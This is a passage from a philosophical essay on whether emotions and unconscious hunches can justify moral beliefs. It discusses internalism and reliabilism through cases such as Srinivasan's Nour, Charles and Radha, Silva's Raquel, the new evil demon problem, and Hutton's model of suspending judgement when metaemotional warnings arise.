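According to Srinivasan, Nour is in the same position as Norman. She has no evidence that she can detect racism, and she isn't aware of the cues that led to her belief. Internalists who use Norman's case against reliabilism therefore have to explain why Nour's case doesn't count equally against internalism. They can look for a difference between the two cases that matters to justification, or argue that our intuitions about Nour are untrustworthy.

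Externalists who say that Nour is justified and Norman isn't also have to explain the difference. They have more options, because they can appeal to differences that neither Nour nor Norman could notice. For instance, they could point out that science can explain how people pick up subtle cues but not how anyone could be clairvoyant. Srinivasan mentions this option, but is inclined to think that either both are justified or neither is.

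### Charles and the Master

Srinivasan adds a case in which the believer, unlike Nour, has evidence against his belief. Charles, a young man from a working-class family, becomes a fellow of an Oxford college. The Master, who says he is also from a working-class family, assures Charles that he will be welcome, and Charles comes to trust his judgement. Then one fellow hears that Charles went to a state school and says he is surprised that Charles is so well-spoken. Others sing the Eton boating song around him in a pub, and he learns that they call him "Chavvy Charles".

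Charles is good at detecting classism, and he reports incidents that he believes are classist. The Master replies that they are harmless examples of the college's communal culture, and gently suggests that Charles is oversensitive because of his background. The Master is wrong because he has absorbed the attitudes of the class he joined. Charles has never heard that this can happen, so he can't use it to explain away what the Master says. He still believes the incidents were classist.

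In Srinivasan's view, Charles is still justified and knows that he has experienced classism, although he may deserve some criticism for being dogmatic. This claim is more radical than the one about Nour, because many externalists accept that misleading evidence can defeat justification. Like Jones in Goldman's example, Charles could have thought through what he was told and given up his belief.

In the standard example, Mary sees a red sculpture in a gallery. An assistant tells her, falsely, that a hidden red light is making it look red, but she ignores this. Most philosophers think her belief that the sculpture is red was justified until she heard the assistant and unjustified afterwards. Srinivasan argues that Charles and Mary are alike, because each has a reliable ability and dismisses an apparently trustworthy person who says the ability has misled them.

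### Why might intuitions about Norman and Nour differ?

Srinivasan's explanation is that Nour and Charles live under "bad ideology", in which widespread false beliefs help sustain a system of oppression that in turn sustains the beliefs. So does a third character, Radha, whose community has taught her that she deserves her husband's beatings. When we think about people in such conditions, we care less about whether they have been careful and responsible than about whether the ideology has distorted their view of the truth. Nour can see through the ideology, partly because of her position in society and partly because she learned the concept of racism, directly or indirectly, from people who opposed it. Norman's case involves no such system, so we ask whether he is behaving responsibly and conclude that he isn't.

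Srinivasan describes this as a psychological explanation, which doesn't by itself show that externalism is true. But it suggests that our judgements about Nour may be more reliable than our judgements about Norman, because racism and classism are part of ordinary life, whereas nobody has met a clairvoyant. Srinivasan also notes that some philosophers choose between concepts of justification partly by their political usefulness, and these philosophers might favour one that credits Nour with knowledge. Pettigrew (2021) opposes this political argument in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*.

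An internalist could reply that we call Nour justified only because we sympathise with victims of racism. To test this, Srinivasan describes Thomas, who grew up among people who all think abortion is permissible. He can't shake the conviction that it is wrong, and his elders tell him that he must hate women. Srinivasan asks us to suppose that abortion really is wrong and that Thomas is sensitive to this fact. Although she thinks abortion is permissible, she still finds it intuitive that Thomas would be justified. Her reaction is some evidence against the objection, but she is only one philosopher, and other readers may find it hard to set their politics aside.

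### A dinner without racism

Schwarz, in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, removes the politics from Nour's case. In this version, the host is not racist but has Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, which shows only in subtle behaviour. Nour's brother has it too, and she has become sensitive to the signs without realising it. She comes to believe that the host has Asperger's but can't say why. Schwarz thinks this belief is also justified. Since ideology plays no part in the case, it can't be the whole reason people judge Nour and Norman differently.

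The variant also helps Srinivasan because readers have no obvious political motive for siding with a guest who notices that someone is autistic. If they still think she is justified, their judgment about the original Nour probably doesn't come from sympathy with the oppressed.

Schwarz thinks the important difference between the two cases is how strange Norman's process is. People often respond to cues they can't name, so Nour has no strong reason to distrust her hunch. Norman has plenty of evidence that people learn about the world through their senses, so he has good reason to distrust a sudden belief about the President. BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence for or against being clairvoyant, but Schwarz finds this hard to imagine. If we add details that make Norman's evidence truly balanced, Schwarz no longer has the intuition that Norman is unjustified.

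This is close to Goldman's view that Norman has a defeater, and it explains the difference more convincingly than ideology does. But it explains only what is wrong with Norman's belief. Someone can have no reason to distrust a hunch and still have no reason to accept it. A reliabilist can say that Nour's sensitivity justifies her belief, but an internalist still has to find something in her own perspective that justifies it.

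Schwarz also questions what Nour's case could establish. Nobody thought externalists were wrong about every case, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a theory. Even if Nour is a counterexample to some forms of internalism, Norman may still be a counterexample to externalism.

Schwarz distinguishes Charles from Mary by asking how much each should change their mind. Mary might reasonably think that one in a thousand red-looking things is really white, so she starts out 99.9 percent confident that the sculpture is red. Suppose she also thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a gallery assistant would call a red sculpture white, and a nine in ten chance that the assistant would tell her if the sculpture were white. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, her confidence should fall to about 53 percent when the assistant says it is white.

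According to Schwarz, Charles is in a different position because by the time he talks to the Master, he is already almost certain that the Master's original assurance was wrong. He therefore expects the Master to deny the problem whether or not there is one. If he is 99.9 percent confident that the incidents were classist, and puts the chance of a denial at 80 percent if they were and 100 percent if they weren't, a denial barely lowers his confidence. Internalists can agree that Charles is justified, because his own evidence still supports his belief.

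The answer depends heavily on these figures. When the Master first reassured Charles, he may not have known how the other fellows would behave. But his later verdict is about incidents Charles has just described, and Charles had thought him an excellent judge of such things. Suppose Charles is 95 percent confident that the incidents were classist and thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the Master would mistake real classism for harmless fun. The Master's denial should then lower Charles's confidence to about 66 percent. The more Charles trusts the Master's judgement at the time of their talk, the more he resembles Mary.

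### Earning the right to a hunch

In *Radical Internalism*, Johnson King (2020) shares Srinivasan's view that ideology sustains oppression and distorts people's beliefs, but defends internalism. Johnson King first argues that if Nour has no idea that people can sense racism, and the thought that her host is racist just pops into her head, it is unclear why she believes it. If she believes it because she assumes that things must be as they seem to her, this is a kind of arrogance, and her belief isn't very well justified. But people who regularly face prejudice often have some grasp of how good they are at spotting it, even if they couldn't explain this in theoretical terms. If Nour has such a grasp, her belief is much better justified, and internalists can explain why.

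Johnson King uses the case of Alice, a white woman, and her colleague Liam, a Black man, to argue against trusting such impressions unconditionally. Over a long period, Alice gets a subtle sense that Liam is more dismissive and aggressive towards her than towards his male colleagues. When she raises this, he tells her that people always see Black men as aggressive, and reminds her of times when he was exceptionally polite. Alice dismisses everything he says because she is sure her impression is correct. Johnson King thinks her belief is not very well justified, even if Liam is treating her in a sexist way and she has reliably detected it.

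Alice's case has the same structure as Charles's, but here the believer may be prejudiced as well as a victim of prejudice. Johnson King points out that this is how things usually are in real life. So if we should trust our intuitions more when cases are realistic, as Srinivasan says, we should trust our intuitions about Alice more than those about Charles.

Srinivasan could say about Alice what she says about Charles, that a believer can be dogmatic, and even blameworthy, while still being justified. The two philosophers disagree here about what justification is for. Johnson King regards it as something people earn by investigating how their evidence might be incomplete or distorted, and proposes three principles:

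- People should find out in which respects they are socially dominant and in which they are marginalised.
- Where they are dominant, they should question their own assumptions and give extra weight to what marginalised people tell them.
- Where they are marginalised, they should be bolder in trusting their own judgement against sceptics from dominant groups.

Justification then comes in degrees. Alice has some, because she is probably good at noticing sexism, but she has ignored how racial stereotypes might affect her. Nour has some if she understands that her experience has made her good at noticing racism.

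This theory may not be internalist. Suppose two guests have the same thoughts, feelings and apparent memories, but only one of them actually examined her own biases. The other falsely remembers doing so. If justification depends on the work a person has actually done, the two guests differ in justification even though they are alike from the inside. To remain an internalist, Johnson King would have to say that both are equally justified.

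The dilemma is also a little unfair to Nour as Srinivasan describes her. She goes over the whole evening looking for reasons rather than just assuming she must be right, so she has done some of the work Johnson King asks for, although she found nothing. And if her sense of her own track record justifies her, she is like Kriegel's ordinary perceiver, who relies on a background belief that experience is a good guide. Her conviction about the host would then not justify anything immediately.

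Johnson King admits that this theory has an uncomfortable result if racist ideology has led Nour to underestimate her own reasoning, so that she has no idea she is good at detecting racism. Nour's belief is then not very well justified, and she is worse off because she is a victim of racism. Johnson King replies that externalists have the same problem, because ideology has contaminated Nour's thinking. But it has distorted only Nour's beliefs about herself. If she still detects other people's racism reliably, an externalist can say that her belief about the host is justified.

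### Does Nour feel anything?

So far, nothing in the case requires Nour to have an emotion. In an earlier draft, Srinivasan wrote that Nour can't shake "the feeling" that her host is racist, which became "the conviction" in the published paper. But even in a note to that draft, Srinivasan denies that Nour has any experience of him as racist. Nour detects his racism unconsciously, and only the belief is conscious.

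If Nour feels nothing, neither emotional dogmatism nor emotional reliabilism applies to her, because both are about beliefs based on emotions. A dogmatist can say that she is justified in some other way, but then has to explain what it is. Goldman's general theory does apply, since it doesn't require a feeling. So if Srinivasan is right about this version of the case, a person can have a justified belief about someone's racism without feeling an emotion or being able to give a reason.

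Hutton argues in *Moral Experience* that moral experiences are emotions, and that apparent examples of moral experience without emotion can be explained away. Srinivasan's claim that Nour has no experience of her host's racism at all is compatible with this view, which would require Nour to feel something only if she were having a moral experience.

Even if Nour feels nothing, mentalists can count her unconscious registering of the cues as support for her belief. Srinivasan answers with the case of Sarah, who has the same unconscious states as Nour but has them because of a kind of unconscious hallucination, not because the cues are real. Mentalists have to say that Sarah is as justified as Nour in believing that her host is racist, but Srinivasan thinks Sarah is plausibly not justified.

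Now suppose that Nour felt uneasy all evening and bases her belief on this unease. A dogmatist can say that she has some justification, because her unease makes the host seem racist and she is aware of nothing that counts against this. She can also notice and report the ground of her belief, so she differs from Norman in a way that internalists can recognise. In this version, her case is no longer a counterexample to internalism.

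But unease is not very specific. A guest might feel uneasy because her host is bored, hostile or unhappy about something else. Nour's unease can immediately justify the belief that her host is racist only if it presents him as racist, and not merely as unpleasant. If she has learned from experience that she feels this way around racists, she can draw the right conclusion, but her justification then depends on what she has learned. Her unease may also fail Echeverri's requirement that a person be aware, or seem to be aware, of ordinary features that the emotion responds to, because she cannot point to a tone of voice or a glance, even after thinking about it.

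Srinivasan also replies to those who think Nour's conscious experience justifies her belief. She imagines a second guest whose experience is exactly like Nour's, but whose host is only a little socially awkward. Srinivasan has the intuition that this guest's belief is not justified. If so, the experience they share can't be what justifies Nour's belief. A dogmatist has to say that the same unease gives both guests the same justification.

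Reliabilists may not be able to agree with Srinivasan about the second guest either. On Goldman's theory, if the guest is usually right about who is racist and this awkward man is a rare exception, her belief is justified although it is false. It is unjustified only if she often mistakes awkwardness for racism. Srinivasan can call the belief unjustified in both cases, because she accepts a stricter externalism on which only true beliefs are justified. The example is therefore a problem for dogmatists only if readers share that view or imagine a guest with poor judgement.

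### Letting any strong hunch justify

An internalist could avoid the question of what Nour feels by saying that the hunch itself justifies her belief. On this view, which Srinivasan calls permissive internalism, a belief is justified if the person is inclined to hold it and has no undefeated evidence that it is defective. Nour meets this condition, but so does Norman, at least as BonJour describes him. Internalists who adopted this view could no longer use Norman's case against reliabilism.

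Srinivasan also thinks the view is too permissive. It implies that a hunch that my lottery ticket will win justifies me in believing that it will. This example is not very persuasive, because anyone who knows how lotteries work has strong evidence that their ticket will lose. A better example is a white person who is used to privileged treatment. When people one day treat her as everyone else's equal, she gets a strong hunch that they are discriminating against her because of her race. The view implies that this hunch justifies her belief if she has no evidence that it is mistaken.

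An emotional dogmatist can reject the permissive view, since a bare inclination to believe something is not an emotional experience. But the white person probably also feels indignant, and her indignation makes the treatment seem unjust. If she has never thought about her privileges, she may not be aware of any defeater, in which case the dogmatist has to accept that she has some justification too. Her case, like the biased interviewer's, shows how hard it is to credit Nour's unease without also crediting feelings that come from prejudice.

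### Raquel's anger

Raquel's case definitely involves emotion. In Silva's *The Epistemic Role of Outlaw Emotions* (2021), she lives in a society that has no concept of sexual harassment. While she is out with friends one night, a stranger squeezes part of her body, smiles at her and walks away. Some of her friends are excited and urge her to talk to him, while others are jealous. Raquel believes that she should be flattered, and she does feel flattered and proud, but she also feels uneasy and angry. Her unease and anger lead her to believe that what the man did was not okay.

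The philosopher Alison Jaggar introduced the term "outlaw emotions" for emotions that conflict with the dominant values a person has absorbed. Fear of a dog that someone knows is harmless may conflict with only one belief, but Raquel's anger conflicts with much of what she believes about men and women. Silva says philosophers generally assume that such emotions can justify beliefs like hers, but argues that their theories don't show how.

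On Brady's view, Raquel's anger motivates her to look for reasons that would justify her belief, but the anger doesn't justify it. The search may go badly, because she will use the same sexist assumptions that her anger calls into question. She may also need to talk to other women who have felt the same way, which could take years. Her belief remains unjustified until she finds those reasons.

Dogmatism seems to suit her better, since it doesn't require her to understand her anger. But her own beliefs are a problem for the dogmatist. She believes that the man's attention was flattering, which is a reason to think he did nothing wrong. She may also believe that emotions are irrational, as sexist societies often teach women, which would be a reason to distrust her anger. Silva argues that outlaw emotions always conflict with beliefs like her belief about the man's attention, so the justification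 these emotions provide is always defeated.

Internalists could respond that only justified beliefs can be defeaters, but they will find it hard to show that Raquel's sexist beliefs are unjustified. The beliefs fit what her friends tell her, how they react, and her own feeling of pride, and further reflection would probably confirm them. An internalist could require that a belief survive years of research and discussion with other women before it can defeat anything. Silva thinks this is too demanding, and adds that some of Raquel's beliefs might survive anyway.

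Reliabilists can say that Raquel's sexist beliefs come from an unreliable process. Silva doubts this too, because oppression makes many beliefs about women true. In Raquel's society, strange men do squeeze women on nights out, and she learned this by ordinary observation and from people she had reason to trust. If the same methods led her to believe that such behaviour is okay, that belief may be justified even though it is false.

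But a reliabilist can treat observing what men do as a different process from concluding that it is acceptable because men do it and women seem to like it. In a sexist society, inferring what is acceptable from what is normal will often lead from true premises to false conclusions, so it fails Goldman's rule for reasoning. Raquel's friends may likewise be reliable about how men behave but unreliable about whether that behavior is wrong.

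Silva proposes a different solution, which combines reliabilism with standpoint epistemology, the view that oppressed people are in a better position to learn about their own oppression. A belief can defeat an outlaw belief only if it is justified and disproportionately common among people in that better position. The belief that it is okay to squeeze a stranger is more common among men than among women, so it can't defeat Raquel's belief. Someone's egalitarian beliefs can still defeat an outlaw emotion such as disgust at an oppressed group.

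Raquel's friends are women too, and none of them objects to what the man did. If women in her society accept such behaviour as often as men do, Silva's rule no longer protects her belief. It is also unclear why the number of other people who share a belief should affect whether Raquel's anger justifies hers, unless that number is evidence of how reliably people form it.

Dogmatists could settle for the more modest conclusion that Raquel's anger might justify her in doubting that she should be flattered, even if it can't yet justify her in believing that the man did something wrong. Her pride makes his act seem flattering and her anger makes it seem wrong, and she can't tell from how these emotions feel which one to trust. But if her sexist beliefs can weaken the justification her anger provides, her anger can also weaken the support for those beliefs. If she later finds that other women feel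 angry about the same thing, she will have a better reason to trust her anger.

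## Deceived people with sincere feelings: is reliability necessary?

Norman, Nour and the woman whose disgust is never wrong all form true beliefs reliably. Their cases test whether reliability is enough for justification, but cannot show whether it is necessary. To test that, philosophers imagine people who think as carefully as anyone else but whose beliefs are nearly all false.

Stewart Cohen devised the standard case, called the new evil demon problem, and published it with Keith Lehrer in 1983. In Descartes's original problem, a demon might be causing all our experiences, and we have to explain how we can know anything about the world. In the new one, we assume that our own senses are reliable and ask about someone the demon really is deceiving.

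Graham gives a modern version in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Norma walks around a park and forms mostly true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but a computer feeds them to her while she floats in a vat of nutrients. Nothing around her is as it seems, and she has no way to find this out.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument against reliabilism, which in Vicki's case runs as follows:

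1. Vicki is no less justified in her beliefs than Norma is in hers.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. Therefore a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Cohen defended the first step by saying that justification is normative. If people believe what their evidence supports, we can't hold them responsible for circumstances they had no way of knowing about. Vicki weighs her evidence just as Norma does, so a critic who calls Vicki's beliefs unjustified will find it hard to say where her thinking went wrong.

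### Fear and guilt in the vat

Harrison gives an emotional version of the problem, adapted here to the same two women. Norma sees a hissing snake with sharp fangs, feels afraid and concludes that it is fearsome. Vicki seems to see the same snake, feels the same fear and draws the same conclusion. Norma's fear usually leads her to true beliefs and Vicki's hardly ever does, so according to emotional reliabilism only Norma's fear justifies her belief.

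Guilt works in the same way. Suppose Norma remembers promising to visit a friend in hospital and then forgetting to go. She feels guilty and believes that she acted wrongly. Vicki has the same apparent memory, guilt and belief, but she made no promise and the friend does not exist. Her belief is false, yet it seems harsh to say that it is less justified than Norma's.

Emotional dogmatists can say the two women are equally justified because their acts seem equally wrong to them. But other internalists can also say the women are equally justified. Vicki's apparent memories give her as much reason to think her feelings are a good guide as Norma has, so she could also meet Kriegel's requirement of a justified background belief. The case is evidence against requiring reliability, but it doesn't show that a feeling is enough by itself to justify a moral belief.

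### Can a demon change what merits fear?

Harrison thinks that emotional reliabilism survives the problem even if reliabilism about perception doesn't. If Norma's fear is reliable, she must be tracking the features that make things fearsome, such as sharp fangs. Vicki is psychologically identical to Norma, so Harrison infers that Vicki tracks these features too. But by stipulation, Vicki's beliefs about what is fearsome are mostly false. Harrison assumes neo-sentimentalism, on which a thing is fearsome just when it merits fear, and concludes that the demon must have changed what merits fear in Vicki's world. The two women then differ in a relevant respect, so it is no problem if only Norma is justified.

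It doesn't follow that Vicki is tracking the same features, because tracking fangs requires real fangs, and she has the experience of seeing fangs when there are none. The computer doesn't have to change what merits fear. A snake like the one she seems to see would merit fear in her world as well as in ours, but her belief is false because there is no snake.

Harrison could suppose instead that the demon leaves Vicki's eyesight alone and deceives her through facts she can't see. She might live among real, fanged snakes that the demon has secretly made harmless. Her fear would then usually be unfitting, even though she sees everything Norma sees. It is harder to construct a case like this for guilt. Johnson King points out that moral facts depend on descriptive facts, so a demon could not make it innocent to break a promise while leaving everything else about the situation the same. It would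 have to change or hide some fact, perhaps by getting the friend to release Vicki from her promise without her finding out.

Even in these versions, the difference between the two women is outside their perspectives. The original problem already includes a difference of this kind, since Norma has trees in front of her and Vicki doesn't. Internalists say that such differences do not affect justification, so finding another one does not answer their objection.

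Part of Harrison's reply can still be saved. Vicki's fear would lead her from true beliefs about snakes to true beliefs about danger, just as Norma's does. If we judge fear by Goldman's rule for reasoning, on which a good process mostly gives true outputs from true inputs, Vicki's fear is a good process. Her conclusion is unjustified only if her belief about the snake is already unjustified, so emotions raise no problem beyond the one about perception. But emotional reliabilism, as Harrison defines it, requires the evaluative beliefs themselves to be mostly true, so it still denies that Vicki is justified.

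### Radha's shame and remorse

Srinivasan describes a deceived person whose belief many people would not call justified. Radha lives in rural India with her husband, Krishnan, who regularly beats her. Afterwards he often says that he regrets having to do it, but that it was her fault for not being obedient or caring enough. The beatings make her feel humiliated and guilty, and she believes she deserves them. Her parents, elders and friends agree, and nobody she knows has ever said otherwise. She has also thought about it thoroughly and concluded that, given the natural roles of men and women, a wife who misbehaves deserves to be beaten.

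According to Srinivasan, Radha's position is like Vicki's. A misogynistic illusion has affected what other people tell her, her feelings of shame and remorse, and her best attempts to think the matter through. She ignores no evidence and does as well as anyone could in her place. Yet Srinivasan thinks her belief is clearly unjustified, because the way she came to hold it keeps her out of touch with the moral facts. Schwarz shares this intuition but rejects the argument for externalism that Srinivasan builds on it.

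Srinivasan supports this verdict by saying that if Radha's belief were justified, only its falsity would stop it from being knowledge. Then if she did deserve the beatings, she would know it, which seems wrong. But justified true beliefs can fall short of knowledge, as Edmund Gettier showed in 1963. Suppose there happened to be a real tree where Vicki seems to see one. Her belief that a tree is there would be true, and many people would call it justified, but she would not know it. Radha's belief could likewise be justified and still fail to be knowledge for some reason besides its falsity.

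Schwarz thinks internalists can treat the two women differently. It perceptually appears to Vicki that she is in a park, and this appearance is evidence that she is. Radha has heard people defend a view, but Schwarz denies that this is in general evidence that the view is correct.

Emotional dogmatists can't fully accept this reply, because Radha's guilt also makes it seem to her that she did something wrong. They can say that her guilt presents only her own behaviour as wrong, and that her belief that she deserved the beating rests on what she has learned about men and women. But they still have to say that her guilt gives her some justification for believing that it was wrong to disobey her husband, unless she has a defeater. Unlike Raquel, who felt some anger, Radha has no feeling that goes against what she was taught.

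An internalist could also treat the women differently by appealing to moral rationalism, the view that people can discover at least some moral truths by reflection alone. If Radha could have discovered by reflection that she does not deserve to be beaten, the internalist can say that her belief is unjustified because she didn't reflect properly. Vicki, however, could never discover by reflection that she is in a vat. Srinivasan answers that this contradicts the case as described, since Radha has reflected as thoroughly as she can, and that quite a few women in the real world are like her.

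The rationalist reply also assumes that people are unjustified whenever better reflection would have corrected them. But a student might carefully check a long mathematical proof and miss a subtle mistake that all her teachers missed too. She still seems justified in believing the result, even though she could in principle have found the mistake by thinking.

Johnson King has a different objection to the comparison. We think Vicki is justified because she can't tell her situation apart from Norma's, and Norma's beliefs are true. Radha has no such counterpart. Moral facts depend on descriptive ones, so nobody in a situation just like Radha's deserves to be beaten. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that Radha is unjustified, because the student has no counterpart with a true belief either. A false mathematical claim is false in every possible situation.

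Johnson King concludes that Radha's belief is fairly well justified if she has repeatedly examined it with care. On this view, calling a belief justified credits the believer with doing her best in bad circumstances. It doesn't endorse patriarchy, just as calling Vicki's beliefs justified doesn't endorse keeping people in vats. Calling Radha's belief unjustified just because ideology has influenced it would treat her as a helpless dupe. People may hesitate to call Radha justified partly because they worry about seeming to agree with her, and this reply should reduce that worry.

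### Excuses

Srinivasan accepts that Radha deserves no blame. A driver who backs carefully out of a driveway and runs over a neighbour's dog has an excuse, but was not justified in killing it. Similarly, Srinivasan thinks Radha has an excuse for her belief but no justification for it. Externalists can say the same about Vicki.

This also gives them a reply to Cohen. When people break a rule because of something they couldn't have known, we often excuse them. If justified beliefs are those that people are permitted to hold, justification can be normative and still depend on facts the believer can't discover. Vicki would hold beliefs she isn't permitted to hold, but she wouldn't be to blame for it.

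However, people can have an excuse for a belief without having much else in its favour. Pettigrew's examples are a belief that someone implants in your brain without your noticing and a wrong answer that results from a small slip in a rushed calculation. Both beliefs are excusable, but most internalists would not call either justified. Vicki and Radha are in a better position, since Vicki believes that she is in a park because she seems to see one, and Radha can give reasons for her belief. If we say only that they have an excuse, we miss the difference between reasoning well from misleading evidence and making an innocent mistake.

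Graham reports that reliabilists who deny that Vicki is justified usually accept that her beliefs are rational. Calling her beliefs rational describes her better than saying she has an excuse. It also makes the disagreement smaller, because many internalists use "justified" and "rational" to mean the same thing.

### Strong and weak justification

Goldman offered a compromise in 1988. A belief is strongly justified only if the process that produced it is reliable in the believer's environment. A belief is weakly justified if the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. On this view, Norma's belief about the snake is strongly justified, and Vicki's is weakly justified. If Radha is blameless, her belief is weakly justified too.

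BonJour complained that this doesn't capture the intuition that Vicki is at least as justified as Norma. Goldman's definitions give each of them a different kind of justification, with none in common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a simple repair, on which a belief is weakly justified whenever the believer is blameless, whether or not the process is reliable. Both women then have weak justification, and Norma also has strong justification. But someone brainwashed into a belief may also be blameless, and as Robert Audi has stressed, Vicki's beliefs seem to have more in their favour than blamelessness.

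Some reliabilists count Vicki's beliefs as fully justified by measuring reliability outside her vat. According to actual-world reliabilism, which Goldman defended at various times, a process justifies beliefs in any possible world if it is reliable in the actual world. Vicki forms her beliefs by trusting her eyes and her fear, so they are justified if doing that is reliable in the actual world. This theory might also give the verdict Srinivasan wants about Radha, because learning from an oppressive community what oppressed people deserve is a poor guide to the truth in the actual world. But we could also describe Radha as thinking over what her family and elders unanimously tell her and then believing it, and people who do that may usually be right, so the verdict depends on how we describe the way she forms her belief.

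Graham rejects actual-world reliabilism because of an example that Goldman credits to Cohen. The inhabitants of another possible world use clairvoyance waves to detect their surroundings as accurately as we do with light and sound. Their beliefs are surely justified, even though clairvoyance isn't reliable in the actual world.

Baysan argues that reliabilists don't need to change their theory. As Harrison explains the argument, reliability is a disposition, and a demon can stop it from showing without removing it, much as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. On this view, Vicki's way of forming beliefs is still reliable. But someone could say the same about Radha's capacity for guilt, which might have been a good guide to wrongdoing if the people around her hadn't taught her to feel guilty about disobedience. To deny that Radha is justified, a reliabilist would have to explain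 why the computer only hides Vicki's reliability while Radha's upbringing destroyed hers.

### Why Pettigrew wants both concepts

Pettigrew follows the philosopher William Alston in thinking that the word "justified" has several legitimate meanings, some internalist and some externalist. Pettigrew compares these to the different meanings of "probability". Suppose someone tells you a coin is biased, but not which way. If you ask whether it is as likely to land heads as tails, the answer is yes if you mean how confident you should be, and no if you mean how the coin itself tends to land. Philosophers accept both concepts of probability and don't argue about which is the real one.

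Srinivasan argued that externalism is better suited to explaining how social structures affect people's beliefs. Pettigrew replies that internalism can explain this equally well. If Charles later reads about false consciousness, he can explain why the Master is mistaken, and his belief becomes justified in the internalist sense. His society explains how he got this justification, because people there developed the idea and he had the time and freedom to read about it.

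According to Pettigrew, we also need the internalist concept for a political task, defending people against "epistemic weapons". These are ways of making people worse off in knowledge, true belief or other things they value as thinkers. Gaslighting, for example, leads people to distrust their own good judgement. Nour might give up her true belief about her host because she can't find any grounds for it, and Charles might give up his because the Master seems to know better. In both cases, gaslighting would succeed because they hold only beliefs they can justify from their own perspective.

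Another epistemic weapon relies on people reasoning badly. Police collect DNA from all 100,000 people in a town, and the first person they pick at random matches DNA from a murder scene. The test wrongly matches 1 percent of innocent people, so it would match about 1,000 of them as well as the murderer. On this evidence, the chance that the suspect is guilty is only about 1 in 1,000. The prosecutor tells the jury about the match and the 1 percent error rate, expecting them to conclude that the suspect is 99 percent likely to be guilty.

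The right defence against these weapons depends on whether people are reasoning badly or reasoning well from misleading evidence. Jurors could learn to take account of how many people the police might have matched. Teaching Nour to reason more carefully might only make her quicker to give up a belief she can't defend. Evidence that people in her position are good at noticing racism would help her more. If Radha is reasoning well from what she has been told, she too needs different evidence, which she might get by meeting women who reject her community's view of marriage.

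Externalists could make the same distinction and call the good reasoners "rational" instead of "justified". Pettigrew objects that the two words don't always apply to the same beliefs. Some philosophers call it rational to ignore base rates, such as the number of people the police might have matched, because the habit generally worked well in the conditions in which humans evolved. But most would agree that the jurors' belief is unjustified. This shows that we need the internalist concept and that "rational" won't always pick it out, though it doesn't show that the concept must be called "justification".

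### If "justified" has two meanings

If Pettigrew is right, reliability is necessary for externalist justification but not for internalist justification. Vicki's guilt then justifies her belief as much as Norma's does in the internalist sense, which meets BonJour's demand, but only Norma's guilt justifies her belief in the externalist sense. Johnson King and Srinivasan could both be right about Radha, since her belief could be fairly well justified in the internalist sense and unjustified in the externalist sense.

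Which sense matters depends on what we want to know. We should ask how reliable people are when deciding whether to accept their moral beliefs, but we need to know how things look to them when deciding whether to blame them or how to change their minds. In a note, Srinivasan considers whether people might need the internalist concept to manage their own beliefs and the externalist one to evaluate others as knowers. On that view, her cases would show that the externalist concept is especially important for judging beliefs that people form under oppression. That concept would give Radha little help in deciding what to believe, because she can't tell that her upbringing has distorted her judgement.

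Confusing the two senses could have serious consequences. Pettigrew imagines a rule that if someone is justified in believing that an approaching person means to harm them, nobody may stop them from defending themselves. If the approaching person is harmless but looks exactly like a known attacker, whether the rule applies depends on which sense of "justified" is meant. Pettigrew proposes specifying the sense in each such rule.

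Even if we accept both senses of justification, emotional dogmatism and emotional reliabilism could each be a bad theory of its own kind. The biased interviewer is still a problem for dogmatists, and Tim, whose feelings a demon keeps accurate, is still a problem for emotional reliabilists.

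## Doubting one's own indignation: reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions

Emotions can mislead people in ordinary life, not only in thought experiments about demons or vats. Someone who has slept badly may get indignant at a harmless remark, and someone who grew up among homophobic people may get indignant at a gay couple holding hands. The unreliability problem is that if emotions are unfitting often enough, believing what they suggest is an unreliable process, and emotional reliabilism then implies that it justifies none of the resulting beliefs.

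Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, gives two reasons to take the problem seriously. Every society has moral flaws, so everyone probably picks up some patterns of feeling that don't match what is right and wrong. Emotions are also noisy, meaning they vary with irrelevant things, such as whether the person is having a bad day. Some studies suggest that hangovers, irritating sounds and foul smells have similar effects. Hutton treats this evidence as provisional because many findings in social psychology have failed to replicate.

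Harrison replies that critics have not shown emotions to be unreliable in general. Prejudice distorts emotions, but background knowledge can improve them, as when someone who knows how hard a piece of music is to play admires the right performances. People also get feedback on their emotions. Someone whose fear doesn't track danger will get hurt more often, and someone who laughs at a joke may reconsider when their mother, whose judgement they respect, calls it cruel. This reply works better for fear than for indignation or guilt, because a dog bite is clear evidence of danger, while a mother may share her child's prejudices.

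### Suspending judgement when there is a warning

Hutton accepts that most people's emotions are unreliable, but argues that people can still form reliable beliefs from them. He starts with an example about eyesight. Saira sees well by day, when 99 percent of her visual experiences are accurate, and badly at night, when only 50 percent are. If she had 500 experiences in each condition and believed them all, 745 of her 1,000 beliefs would be true. But she suspends judgement at night, so she forms only 500 beliefs, of which 495 are true. Her beliefs are 99 percent reliable, although her eyesight is only 74.5 percent reliable.

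A person may be indignant about a remark and also embarrassed at being so indignant. Philosophers call an emotion about another emotion a metaemotion, and it can sometimes be a sign that the first emotion is unfitting. Hutton imagines a woman called Amina, 80 percent of whose moral emotions are fitting. Out of every 1,000, she is embarrassed by 160 of the 200 unfitting ones and 40 of the 800 fitting ones. If she suspends judgement whenever she is embarrassed, she avoids 160 false beliefs and gives up 40 true ones. Of the 800 beliefs she still forms, 760 are true, so her way of forming beliefs is 95 percent reliable.

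Amina can do better by also paying attention to feelings of doubt about whether a remark was really wrong. In Hutton's model, 192 of her unfitting emotions and 48 of her fitting ones come with at least one of the two warnings. If she suspends judgement in these cases, she forms 760 beliefs, of which 752 (98.9 percent) are true. Hutton compares her to a gardener who misidentifies one or two flowers in every hundred. Most of us would say that this gardener can know that a flower is a fuchsia.

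The effect of any set of warnings follows from a simple formula:

true beliefs ÷ false beliefs = (fitting emotions ÷ unfitting emotions) × (share of fitting emotions without a warning ÷ share of unfitting emotions without a warning)

When Amina relies on embarrassment alone, she forms 4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.20) = 19 true beliefs for every false one. Warnings improve her reliability only if they accompany unfitting emotions more often than fitting ones.

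### How good do the warnings have to be?

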